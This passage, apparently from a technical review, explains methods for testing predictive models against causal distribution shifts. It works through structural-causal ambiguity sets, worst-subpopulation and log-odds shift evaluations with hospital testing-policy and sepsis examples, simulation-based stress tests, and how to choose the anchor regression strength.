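Another line of work keeps the radius but measures distance through the causal equations. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) starts from the Wasserstein distance, the transport cost of moving probability mass from one distribution to another. It admits only distributions that the same structural equations generate from mutually independent noise terms. The noise distributions may change, and the size of a change is the smallest transport cost of moving each of them separately.

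Their example has two variables, age $A$ and education $E$, with

$$A := U_A, \qquad E := \alpha A + U_E.$$

A distribution in the set can describe an older population, with education changing by $\alpha$ for each unit of age, or a population whose education varies more at any given age. It cannot have a different $\alpha$, and education cannot influence age. An ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius always contains the structural set and also allows these last two changes.

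Cheridito and Eckstein proposed an intermediate set in 2023 that preserves the causal graph but not the equations, so $\alpha$ can change. Ehyaei and colleagues compared its worst cases with those of their own set at a radius of 0.4. When only the graph was fixed, the worst-case expected value was 29.6 per cent higher for the squared difference between age and education, and 1.9 per cent higher for their squared sum. The benefit of also fixing the equations therefore depends on the loss function.

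Knowing the equations also helps with sampling error. An analyst may want the smallest radius at which the set contains the distribution behind $N$ observations. For an ordinary ball in $d \geq 3$ dimensions, this radius shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. If the equations are known and each noise term is a single number, it shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ for the basic Wasserstein distance. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data for the ordinary ball and four times as much when the equations are known. This radius covers only sampling error, so guarding against a future shift requires an additional allowance.

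Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, use a similar set to translate a detailed causal model, for instance of individual neurons, into a coarser one of brain regions, so that an intervention has matching effects in both. Earlier methods learned the translation for one fixed distribution of the noise. Felekis and colleagues choose the translation with the smallest worst-case mismatch over Wasserstein balls around the noise distributions of the two models. A radius of zero gives the earlier methods, and a larger radius requires the translation to work under more conditions.

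Both papers assume additive noise and no hidden confounders. The second assumption is a large limitation compared with anchor regression, which allows hidden confounders and does not need the equations. Ehyaei and colleagues also lack a duality theorem that would turn the worst case over their set into a simple penalty. In their experiment they approximated the worst case by generating 10,000 distributions, which is feasible for two variables but is not a way to train a predictor. The radius also remains a shared limit on all the shifts, so the worst case can still include a shift in the outcome's own noise.

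## How is a finished model tested against a change in one mechanism?

Training a predictor against a non-linear shift set is hard because the worst case changes whenever the predictor does. Once the model is finished, each case in an evaluation data set has a fixed, known loss. A new testing policy at a hospital then changes only how often each kind of patient occurs, so an analyst can estimate the model's loss under that policy by reweighting the same patients. This doesn't require linearity, and a regulator who has the model's predictions and the true outcomes can do it without access to the model's code.

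The analyst must still choose which weights to allow. Subbaswamy and colleagues limit the size of a subpopulation, and Thams and colleagues bound the parameters of a mechanism.

### A testing policy in numbers

In the simplest version of the laboratory-testing example by Thams and colleagues, half of the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 27 per cent of the healthy patients and 73 per cent of the sick ones. The results are normally distributed with variance one and mean $-0.5$ for healthy patients and $0.5$ for sick ones. A diagnostic model uses only whether the test was ordered and its result.

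The best such model calls every untested patient healthy, because 73 per cent of them are. It calls a tested patient sick unless the result is below $-1$. The threshold is that low because the order is itself evidence of illness. The model's error rates are then:

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 69% | 0% |
| Sick patients | 7% | 100% |

Let $q_0$ be the share of healthy patients who get the test and $q_1$ the share of sick patients who do. As long as the laboratory and the patient population stay the same, the accuracy is

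$$0.5 + 0.467\,q_1 - 0.346\,q_0.$$

At the original rates this is 75 per cent. It falls if doctors test more healthy patients or fewer sick ones.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues starts by sorting the variables into three groups. The immutable variables $Z$ keep their distribution. The mutable variables $W$ may change their distribution given $Z$. The remaining variables $V$ respond to $W$ and $Z$ as before. In the example, $Z$ is the disease, $W$ is the order and $V$ is the test result. The joint distribution is

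$$P(Z)\,P(W \mid Z)\,P(V \mid W, Z),$$

and only the middle factor changes.

The reviewer then chooses a proportion $p$ and looks for the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss. The selection may depend only on $W$ and $Z$, and it must keep the same share $p$ of cases at every value of $Z$, so that the mix of immutable variables stays the same. Write $\mu(W,Z)$ for the expected loss of cases with given values of $W$ and $Z$, and $h(W,Z)$ for the fraction of them that the selection keeps. The worst-case risk is

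$$R_p = \sup_{0 \le h \le 1} \frac1p\,\mathbb{E}[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,Z) \mid Z] = p.$$

The selection multiplies the probability of each value of $W$ by $h/p$, which is at most $1/p$, so a value with probability $q$ given $Z$ can rise to at most $q/p$. The allowed distributions of $W$ given $Z$ therefore form a ball of radius $\log(1/p)$ around the original one, where distance is the log of the largest ratio of new to old probability. The ball surrounds one mechanism instead of the whole distribution.

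At $p = 0.5$, the testing rate among healthy patients and the share of sick patients who go untested can both rise from 27 to 54 per cent. Both changes hurt the model, and its accuracy falls to 53 per cent. Below $p = 0.27$ the cap no longer binds. The worst subpopulation then consists of healthy patients who were all tested and sick patients who were not, and accuracy is 15 per cent. A reviewer who asks about the worst 20 per cent of cases is therefore asking about a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, though the request may seem moderate. Thams and colleagues use this example to argue that a plausible-looking proportion can imply an implausible testing policy.

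Searching over all functions $h$ directly would be awkward. The problem has a dual form that avoids it:

$$R_p = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(\mu(W,Z) - \eta(Z))_+}{p} + \eta(Z)\right],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The function $\eta(Z)$ is the threshold that separates the worst share $p$ of expected losses from the rest among cases with the same $Z$. In statistical terms it is a conditional quantile. For sick patients at $p = 0.5$, 27 per cent have an expected loss of 1 and the others 0.07, so the threshold is 0.07 and the formula gives $0.93 \times 0.27/0.5 + 0.07 = 0.57$. For healthy patients the threshold is 0 and the result is $0.69 \times 0.27/0.5 = 0.37$. The average is 0.47, which matches the accuracy of 53 per cent.

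### Estimating the worst case from records

With two yes-or-no variables, the analyst can compute $\mu$ and $\eta$ by counting. Real records contain continuous measurements and many combinations of values, so the analyst has to fit both functions with machine learning. Plugging the fitted functions into the dual gives a biased result, because flexible methods converge slowly as the sample grows and tend to smooth over small groups with high losses.

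Subbaswamy and colleagues correct this with a technique called debiased machine learning. They split the data into several parts. For each part, they fit $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$ on the others and mark a case as selected, $\hat h_i = 1$, if its expected loss $\hat\mu_i$ exceeds its threshold $\hat\eta_i$. The estimate is the average over all cases of

$$\frac{(\hat\mu_i - \hat\eta_i)_+}{p} + \hat\eta_i + \frac{\hat h_i\,(\ell_i - \hat\mu_i)}{p},$$

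where $\ell_i$ is the observed loss. The last term is the correction. Since $(\hat\mu_i - \hat\eta_i)_+ = \hat h_i(\hat\mu_i - \hat\eta_i)$, the whole expression simplifies to

$$\hat\eta_i + \frac{\hat h_i\,(\ell_i - \hat\eta_i)}{p}.$$

The predicted losses cancel out of the estimate and only determine which cases count as the worst. If the selection keeps a share $p$ of the cases at every value of $Z$, the thresholds cancel too, and the estimate is the average observed loss of the selected cases.

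This makes the estimate tolerant of errors in the fitted functions. If the predicted losses have a small error $e$, the selection goes wrong only for cases within about $e$ of the threshold, and each such mistake changes the loss by about $e$, so the total effect is of order $e^2$. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that if the errors in both functions shrink faster than $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of cases, the estimate converges at the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$ and is approximately normal, which gives a confidence interval. They also assume that the predicted losses have no ties at the threshold. When $W$ takes only a few values, they break ties by adding a little random noise, which changes the target by no more than the largest value of the noise.

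Small proportions leave few cases to average, and smoothing can hide rare groups with high losses, so the estimated worst case may be too low unless the data set is very large. Whatever the proportion, the test cannot cover cases that never occur in the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a model for intensive care cannot be evaluated on emergency department records alone.

Later work applies this kind of estimator to decision rules, such as a rule for choosing treatments. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) gives a debiased estimate of a fixed rule's value when the distribution of outcomes for a given kind of case may change. This estimate also converges at the rate $N^{-1/2}$.

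### When the shift is a change of policy

The formula for $R_p$ does not involve causes, so it gives a value for any choice of $Z$ and $W$. Subbaswamy and colleagues also prove under what conditions that value describes an intervention on the mechanism that produces $W$.

If there are no hidden confounders and $W$ is a single variable, it is enough for $Z$ to contain every variable that $W$ does not influence, directly or indirectly. Given the direct causes of $W$, the other variables in $Z$ carry no further information about it, so the distribution of $W$ given $Z$ is the mechanism itself. $Z$ must exclude variables that $W$ influences. For example, if $Z$ included test results, the reviewer would hold their distribution fixed while changing who gets the test, and that shift would not correspond to any testing policy.

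Extra variables that come before $W$ do no harm. They let the new policy use information the old one ignored, for example if a hospital starts to order tests by age. Thams and colleagues prove the same for their method, provided that the new dependence does not create a loop in the causal graph.

If there are hidden confounders, $Z$ must contain the direct causes of $W$ and also the variables linked to $W$ through hidden common causes, along with the direct causes of those variables. For example, a doctor might order a test because the patient looks pale. If the record omits the pallor but includes a blood pressure reading that depends on the same unrecorded condition, then the blood pressure and its recorded causes belong in $Z$.

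### The sepsis experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency department visits to Hospital A, and 2.1 per cent of the patients had sepsis. They trained a standard random forest on 17 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographics, and held out 10,000 patients for evaluation. The mutable variables were records of whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, and the immutable variables were sepsis status and demographics.

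Hospital B, in the same network, had a similar patient population but ordered tests for 23 per cent of patients, compared with 11 per cent at Hospital A. In the worst subpopulations from Hospital A, the share of patients with a test rose as the proportion $p$ fell, reaching 23 per cent at $p = 0.39$. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the estimated worst case at $p = 0.39$.

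This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the proportion came from Hospital B's own testing rate. A worst-case estimate should usually be worse than the observed result, so their near-equality needs explaining. One reason may be that sepsis was more common at Hospital B (2.8 per cent), which lowers the accuracy of a model that misses cases.

They also compared the standard model with one trained to be insensitive to testing policy, using training data weighted so that orders were approximately random with respect to sepsis and demographics. This second model did better on its worst subpopulations, significantly so for $p \le 0.1$. The standard model did better than qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use, on all of the standard model's worst subpopulations.

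As the subpopulations shrank, the correlation between sepsis and test orders weakened. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would lose accuracy at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. They still judged it safe for a wide range of testing policies, since even doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

That judgement depends heavily on the measure. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9 per cent of these patients, so a small drop in accuracy could mean many missed cases. The interpretation also assumes a causal graph in which doctors' orders depend on sepsis status and demographics but not directly on vital signs. If a fast heart rate prompts doctors to order tests whether or not the patient has sepsis, the worst subpopulation differs in heart rate as well as in testing policy.

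### Bounded changes in the log-odds

Thams and colleagues describe the new mechanism with a formula instead of a selection. They assume that $W$ given $Z$ follows a conditional exponential family, which means that its density has the form

$$P(W \mid Z) = g(W)\exp\!\big(\eta(Z)^\top T(W) - c(\eta(Z))\big).$$

Here $T(W)$ is a summary of $W$, $\eta(Z)$ is the natural parameter, which governs the distribution, and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the threshold above.) For a yes-or-no variable, $T(W) = W$ and $\eta$ is the log-odds, so the assumption rules nothing out, because any probability has log-odds. Normal, Poisson and gamma distributions also have this form.

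A shift replaces $\eta(Z)$ by $\eta(Z) + s(Z;\delta)$, where the reviewer chooses the function $s$ and bounds the parameter $\delta$. The ratio of new to old probability is then

$$r_\delta = \exp\!\big(s(Z;\delta)^\top T(W)\big)\,\exp\!\big(c(\eta(Z)) - c(\eta(Z) + s(Z;\delta))\big).$$

For the test order $O$, which is 1 if the doctor orders a test and 0 if not, it becomes

$$r_\delta = e^{sO}\,\frac{1 + e^{\eta}}{1 + e^{\eta + s}}.$$

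In the example, healthy patients have log-odds of $-1$ of being tested. A shift of $+2$ raises their testing rate from 27 to 73 per cent, so the formula multiplies the weight of a tested healthy patient by 2.72 and that of an untested one by 0.37. The expected loss after the shift is the average of $r_\delta\,\ell$ over the old data. Calculating it this way is called importance sampling.

The reviewer can shift all patients' log-odds by the same amount or shift the log-odds of healthy and sick patients separately. The table compares these choices with the worst subpopulations.

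| Permitted change | Healthy patients tested, worst case | Sick patients tested, worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Subpopulation, $p = 0.8$ | 34% | 66% | 69% |
| Subpopulation, $p = 0.5$ | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| Subpopulation, $p < 0.27$ | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Same log-odds shift for everyone, between $-2$ and $+2$ | 5% | 27% | 61% |
| Separate log-odds shifts, each between $-2$ and $+2$ | 73% | 27% | 37% |

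With a common shift, the worst case is a cut in testing. An increase of 2 would leave the accuracy at 69 per cent, because the model loses less accuracy from unnecessary tests than from missing ones. With separate shifts, the worst case swaps the two testing rates. The worst subpopulation at $p = 0.37$ shows the same swap, so the two methods can describe the same change. However, the proportion $p$ is a single number, whereas the function $s$ lets the reviewer rule out policies that treat sick and healthy patients in opposite ways.

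Thams and colleagues suggest using this freedom in rounds, with a domain expert. In their simulation, a predictor fitted to a sample had a worst-case accuracy of 16 per cent when shifts were unlimited. The policy behind this result tests only healthy patients, so an expert would reject it. The researchers then limited how much the gap in log-odds between sick and healthy patients could change, and the worst case became a hospital that tests nobody, with an accuracy of 50 per cent. Finally, they allowed only a common shift that lowers the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, and the worst-case accuracy was 69 per cent. Each round raises the worst-case accuracy by shrinking the set of allowed shifts, so the result depends on whether the expert had good reasons to reject the earlier policies.

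Exchanging the two rates leaves half of the patients sick and half of them tested, so only the association between disease and testing changes. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) builds tests of this kind for classifiers that run on top of large models of physiological recordings, with the recording's source in place of testing. The tests reweight the same held-out recordings so that the association between diagnosis and source is as in training, absent or reversed, while the frequency of each diagnosis and each source stays fixed. Vulnerability is measured as the drop in performance from the training association to the reversed one, minus the same drop for a control classifier. Since the recordings are identical throughout, the result isolates how much the classifier relies on the association.

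### A quadratic approximation

Importance sampling has two drawbacks. A few cases with large weights can dominate the average, especially for continuous variables. For example, if $X$ is standard normal, the loss is $X$ itself, and the mean shifts by two standard deviations, the variance of the importance sampling estimate is about 924 divided by the sample size. Finding the worst $\delta$ is also difficult, because the loss as a function of $\delta$ can have many peaks.

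Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function around the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \mathbf{H}\,\delta.$$

In the normal example, the quadratic estimate has a variance of 81 divided by the sample size.

The gradient $g$ and the matrix of second derivatives $\mathbf{H}$, called the Hessian, turn out to be covariances that one can estimate from the old data without any weights. Take one variable $W$ and the shift $s = \delta$. Differentiating the logarithm of the density with respect to $\delta$ gives $\varepsilon = T(W) - \mathbb{E}[T(W) \mid Z]$, the part of $T(W)$ that $Z$ does not predict. The first derivative of the expected loss at $\delta = 0$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,\varepsilon]$, or

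$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell, T(W) \mid Z)\big].$$

Differentiating again gives

$$\mathbf{H} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell, \varepsilon\varepsilon^\top \mid Z)\big].$$

The gradient is large if, among cases with the same $Z$, the model's loss rises or falls with $W$. To estimate the gradient and the Hessian, the analyst regresses the loss on $Z$ and $T(W)$ on $Z$, then averages products of the residuals. When several mechanisms shift at once, the Hessian also contains the covariance of the loss with products of their residuals.

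For the common shift in the testing example, with the error rate as the loss, $g = -0.024$ and $\mathbf{H} = 0.074$. The small negative gradient means that slightly more testing would lower the error rate. At $\delta = -1$ the approximation gives an error rate of 0.313, and the true value is 0.308. At $\delta = -2$ it gives 0.447, and the true value is 0.391.

The approximation fails to the extent that the second derivative changes along the way. If $\mathbf{H}(t\delta)$ is the Hessian at a point between the training distribution and the shift, the error is at most

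$$\tfrac12 \sup_{0\le t\le1} \big\|\mathbf{H}(t\delta) - \mathbf{H}(0)\big\|\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where the first norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. In the example at $\delta = -2$ this bound is 0.20, almost four times the actual error of 0.056. If the shift moves the mean of a normal predictor and the model's predictions are off by the same constant everywhere, the bound is zero and the approximation is exact.

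The quadratic is also exact in the linear model behind anchor regression, when the anchor is normally distributed, the shift changes its mean, and the loss is squared error. Maximising the quadratic over the shift set of anchor regression then gives the anchor regression criterion. Thams and colleagues suggest that one could train non-linear models against the quadratic worst case in the same way, but leave open whether the resulting minimax problem is tractable.

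The worst shift of bounded size, $\|\delta\| \le \lambda$, maximises a quadratic that may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. General problems of this type are intractable, but this one has a single quadratic constraint and is known as the trust region problem. If the maximum lies on the boundary, it satisfies

$$(\nu I - \mathbf{H})\,\delta = g$$

for some number $\nu$ at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{H}$. A solver can therefore search over $\nu$ instead of over all directions of $\delta$.

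With $\lambda = 2$ and separate shifts for healthy and sick patients, the method raises the log-odds of testing by 1.05 for healthy patients and lowers them by 1.70 for sick ones, so doctors test 51 per cent of healthy patients and 33 per cent of sick ones. The quadratic approximation underestimates the accuracy under this shift, giving 44 per cent when the true figure is 47.7 per cent. The shift is still nearly the worst in the set, since none brings accuracy below 47.5 per cent. An analyst can correct the estimate by computing the loss for this one shift with importance sampling.

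### Synthetic faces

The largest experiment by Thams and colleagues takes the same approach with a computer vision model that predicts gender from photographs of faces. They do not endorse this task, but chose it because researchers often use it to study bias. They generated the faces artificially so that they would know the true loss after every shift. A causal graph determined attributes such as age, baldness, glasses and lipstick, and a neural network trained on photographs of celebrities produced an image with those attributes. The shifts changed the log-odds of eight attributes, with a separate parameter for each combination of values of an attribute's direct causes, for a total of 31 parameters.

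The model's original accuracy was 91.2 per cent. With $\lambda = 2$, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered it to 87.4 per cent on average over 100 simulated evaluation sets of 1,000 images each. The shifts found by importance sampling lowered it only to 88.9 per cent. The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96 per cent of the runs and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for importance sampling. In a typical run, the worst shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 5 to 11 per cent and lowered the share of young women who wear lipstick from 92 to 87 per cent. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

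The table shows how the estimates hold up as the permitted shifts grow. All entries are average accuracies.

| $\lambda$ | Shift found with the quadratic: true | Same shift: quadratic estimate | Same shift: importance sampling estimate | Shift found with importance sampling: true | Same shift: importance sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
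| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

Importance sampling is unreliable when it is also used to search for the worst shift, because the search favors shifts for which a few heavily weighted images happen to exaggerate the loss. It works well for checking a shift found by another method, where its estimate stays within about two percentage points of the true value even at $\lambda = 10$.

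The experiment shows that the calculation is accurate when the mechanisms are known and the shift is of the assumed kind. Because it uses generated faces, it cannot show whether collections of real photographs differ in these ways.

### Simulating the changed mechanism

Reweighting only changes how much each case in the data counts, so it can't test a model on a kind of case the data lacks, such as a different kind of image from a new scanner. Thams and colleagues name this as a limitation. Work from 2026 uses simulation instead of weights. The analyst fits a causal model, changes one of its mechanisms and generates new cases.

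Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, fitted a complete structural causal model to a survey about mental health in the technology industry. They used it to test a classifier that predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. In their scenario, employees whose mental health interferes with their work turn to self-help more often, which weakens the link between interference and treatment. They simulated this by reducing the corresponding coefficients step by step. At first, 78 per cent of the classifier's positive predictions were correct. When the coefficients had been reduced by about 35 per cent, that share fell below 70 per cent, the minimum they had set in advance.

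Standard monitoring would not have helped, because the distribution of the predictors did not change. Statistical tests on individual variables and on their joint distribution did not reliably detect the shift. Such monitoring would also fail for any other change in the outcome's mechanism if the outcome influences none of the predictors.

Over 50 repetitions of the simulation, the breaking point had a 95 per cent interval from 21 to 44 per cent, and Lafrance and colleagues treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The repetitions drew new respondents from the same fitted equations, so the interval leaves out any error in the equations. The fitted model also assumes linear effects (on the log-odds, for categorical variables) and no hidden confounders. Reweighting, by contrast, needs a model only of the mechanism that changes.

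It is often more useful to ask how large a change must be to cause a given amount of damage than to ask how much damage a change of a given size could cause. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) computes the smallest perturbation of the whole distribution that produces a chosen loss of performance. The perturbation may alter both the recorded values and the weights of the cases, so the measure does not isolate a change in one mechanism.

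Simulation has its clearest advantage on medical images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a causal generative model to simulate how a patient's X-ray would have looked if taken on another scanner. They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one scanner, tested them on simulated images from another, and compared the results with those on real images from that scanner. Across 18 classifiers, the simulated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.30 for the best of the usual simple edits, such as adjusting sharpness or contrast.

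The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it combines classifiers that moved to a harder scanner with classifiers that moved to an easier one, and the simulation correctly predicted whether each group's scanner was harder or easier. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank measure, was only 0.49. If every classifier changed in the same direction as its group, this value implies that the simulation ranked classifiers facing the same scanner no better than chance. The simulation would then be useful for judging scanners but much less useful for choosing between classifiers. For mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the simulation underestimated the loss, particularly on one of the three new scanners.

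The generative model also learned from images taken with the new scanner, but not from diagnoses for them. A hospital therefore does not have to pay experts to label those images, but it cannot use the model for a scanner that has not yet produced any. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses generated images in a similar way to study differences between patient groups. It measures how stable a classifier's predictions are, and these measures correlate strongly with real performance gaps between groups. They do not require diagnoses either.

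An analyst comparing decision rules may not have to rerun the simulation for each one. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) considers worst cases in which the coefficients, intercepts and noise terms of structural equations can change. It proves that, in its setting, the worst case is the same for every decision rule, so an analyst can find it once and then look for the best rule. Predictive models have no such shortcut, because the worst case depends on the model.

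### Testing the wrong mechanism

All these methods test a model only against the shifts that the reviewer chooses. Thams and colleagues warn that if those shifts miss an important real change, the worst-case loss will look better than it should, which can create false confidence. Suppose that a reviewer of the testing example allows only the modest common shift from the last round and reports a worst-case accuracy of 69 per cent. If the next hospital keeps the old testing policy but has a laboratory machine that reads two units too low, the accuracy is 60 per cent. Thams and colleagues add that a model with a low worst-case error can still be objectionable. For example, a medical imaging model might depend on a patient's race without losing much accuracy under small shifts.

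Ignoring unobserved variables can also make estimates of performance on new data too optimistic, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found in experiments with language models.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of choosing the wrong mechanism. Its main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a software fault records zeros for customers who are as active as ever. The recorded data may look the same in both cases, and the outcomes are known only later.

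Two standard methods each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting treats the change as real and gives more weight to past customers with low activity. Optimal transport treats the change as a recording error, so it matches current records to past customers and keeps the past outcomes. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's actual F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1.

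| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Assume customers changed | Assume recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When only one of the two changes occurred, the method that assumed that change gave the best estimate, and the method that assumed the other change did worse than making no adjustment. Neither method improved on the unadjusted estimate when both changes occurred together.

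Leest and colleagues propose identifying which mechanism changed before testing the model. Software can log failed table joins and outdated values, and the analyst can reproduce those faults on older data with known outcomes, along with the remaining change in the customers. In their experiments on real data sets with simulated faults, separating software faults from changes in the customers generally improved the estimates. This works because the company runs the software and can inspect each step. Hospitals rarely keep a comparable log of why doctors order tests, so a reviewer of a diagnostic model has to ask people who know the hospital.

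## How is the permitted size of a shift chosen?

A hospital that knows which mechanism is likely to change still has to decide how much change to guard against. A causal model does not determine this amount, and every method described so far has at least one parameter that sets it. Anchor regression has the strength $\gamma$, the worst-subpopulation test has the proportion $p$, and the test of Thams and colleagues has a bound $\lambda$ on the change in log-odds. CVaR anchor regression has two parameters, $\gamma$ and the tail share $\alpha$. Londschien proves that the CVaR shift set contains the ordinary anchor regression set of strength $\gamma$ and lies inside the one of strength $\gamma/\alpha$, which is ten times as large a strength when $\alpha = 0.1$.

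The linear methods have a common form, which Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, set out for shifts that act only on the predictors. Their model is

$$X = v + \eta, \qquad Y = X^\top\beta + \xi,$$

where $v$ is the shift and hidden confounders may make the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated. The user supplies a matrix $V_{\max}$ that bounds the second moment of the shift, $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq V_{\max}$. The predictor with the smallest worst-case risk then has the coefficients

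$$b = \beta + (V_{\max} + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\eta\xi},$$

where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of $\eta$ and $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ its covariance with $\xi$. Anchor regression sets $V_{\max}$ to $\gamma$ times the average of $\mu_e\mu_e^\top$ over the training environments, where $\mu_e$ is the mean shift in environment $e$. DRIG also includes the spread of the shifts in each environment.

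In the small model of the earlier sections, $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, and the formula becomes $b = 1 + 2/(V_{\max}+2)$. Kostin and colleagues note that a user who knows nothing about future shifts can always choose a bound that is large in every direction. The coefficient then approaches the causal value of 1, whose error without a shift is 5.00, compared with 3.00 for the best coefficient. Such a user therefore ends up with the cautious causal predictor that bounded shifts were meant to improve on.

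### Strength as a quantile

Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that $\gamma$ can stand for a probability. Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and the anchor are jointly normal with mean zero, and write $R = Y - X^\top b$ for the residual. For a given value of the anchor, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2 \mid A] = \mathbb{E}\big[((I-P_A)R)^2\big] + (P_A R)^2.$$

The first term is the same for every value of the anchor, because normal variables have a constant spread around their conditional mean. The second is the square of a normal variable with mean zero, so it exceeds $1.96^2 = 3.84$ times its average in 5 per cent of cases. The error therefore exceeds the anchor regression criterion with $\gamma = 3.84$ for only 5 per cent of anchor values. For any other percentage, $\gamma$ is the corresponding quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

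A second version of the result covers separate environments, such as hospitals. It requires that the hospitals' mean shifts be independent draws from one normal distribution, that patients vary around those means in the same way at every hospital, and that the criterion weight all hospitals equally.

Under the same kind of assumptions, Londschien's results on tail averages give the strength that minimises the average error among the worst environments.

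| Share of environments in the tail | $\gamma$ that minimises the error only this share exceeds | $\gamma$ that minimises the average error within this share |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| 10% | 2.71 | 4.39 |
| 5% | 3.84 | 5.58 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 8.45 |

Least squares thus minimises the error level that about a third of environments exceed. In the small model with a normal anchor, choosing $\gamma = 3.84$ gives the coefficient 1.34 and an error of at most 4.32 in 95 per cent of environments, compared with 4.93 for least squares.

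Rothenhäusler and colleagues nevertheless advise against choosing $\gamma$ this way, because the link between $\gamma$ and the quantiles is more complicated when the data are not normal. In the original version of the small model, for example, the anchor is $+1$ or $-1$, so every environment has a shift of the same size. In every environment, least squares has an error of 3.67 and the predictor with $\gamma = 3.84$ has an error of 3.98, so the extra protection is wasted.

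Suppose instead that the anchor is zero in 90 per cent of environments and $\pm 3.16$ in the rest, which gives it the same variance. The formula still gives 4.32 as the error that only 5 per cent of environments exceed, but the true value for that predictor is 5.04. The best strength for this quantile is 10, which lowers the error to 4.67.

Having few environments causes a further difficulty even if the shifts are normal, because the average squared shift is an estimate. Suppose a predictor is fixed in advance and its mean residuals across environments are normal with mean zero. To cover a new environment with 95 per cent probability, the analyst must multiply the average squared mean residual of the earlier environments by 3.84 if there are very many of them, 4.35 if there are 20, 4.96 if there are 10 and 6.61 if there are 5. These multipliers are quantiles of the F distribution. For a fitted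 predictor the multiplier should be larger still, because the fit has already made the mean residuals in the earlier environments small.

### Holding out whole environments

Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing $\gamma$ by a form of cross-validation. The analyst picks a quantile, such as 90 per cent, and divides the data into parts so that each environment appears in only one part. For each candidate $\gamma$, the analyst leaves out one part at a time, fits the model to the rest, computes the error in each environment of the omitted part and records the chosen quantile of those errors. The analyst then selects the $\gamma$ with the lowest average quantile across the parts. On data about bicycle rentals, with each day as an environment, this gave a $\gamma$ of about 2 for the 90 per cent quantile, while the formula for normal data gives 2.71.

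Dividing the data by environment is essential. If an analyst splits patients at random, every hospital contributes to both the fitting and the test data, so the test contains no new shifts and a strength close to 1 will tend to score best.

The selected strength also depends on how the held-out errors are summarised. If the held-out environments resemble the others, their average error is the ordinary mean squared error, which least squares minimises. An analyst who averages should therefore expect a strength near 1, however large the shifts are. Values above 1 come mainly from having few environments or from departures from the linear model. Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression to intensive care data from nine databases and selected $\gamma$ by leaving out one database at a time and averaging the errors. The selected values typically lay between 1 and 4. The researchers consider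 such values reasonable for hospitals similar to the six databases used in training but too small for the three they had set aside as most dissimilar, which include a children's hospital in China.

Bühlmann and Ćevid suggest choosing the $\gamma$ that performs best in the worst held-out environment. This fits the aim of the method better, but Londschien and colleagues found a drawback in their data. Prediction was much harder in some databases than in others, and these differences were far larger than the gains from anchor regression. Suppose a predictor has a residual variance of 9 and a mean residual of 0.5 in one hospital, and a variance of 4 and a mean residual of 1.5 in another. Its mean squared errors are 9.25 and 6.25, so the first hospital is the worst, although the second has shifted far more. This rule would then choose $\gamma$ to suit a hospital that has hardly shifted.

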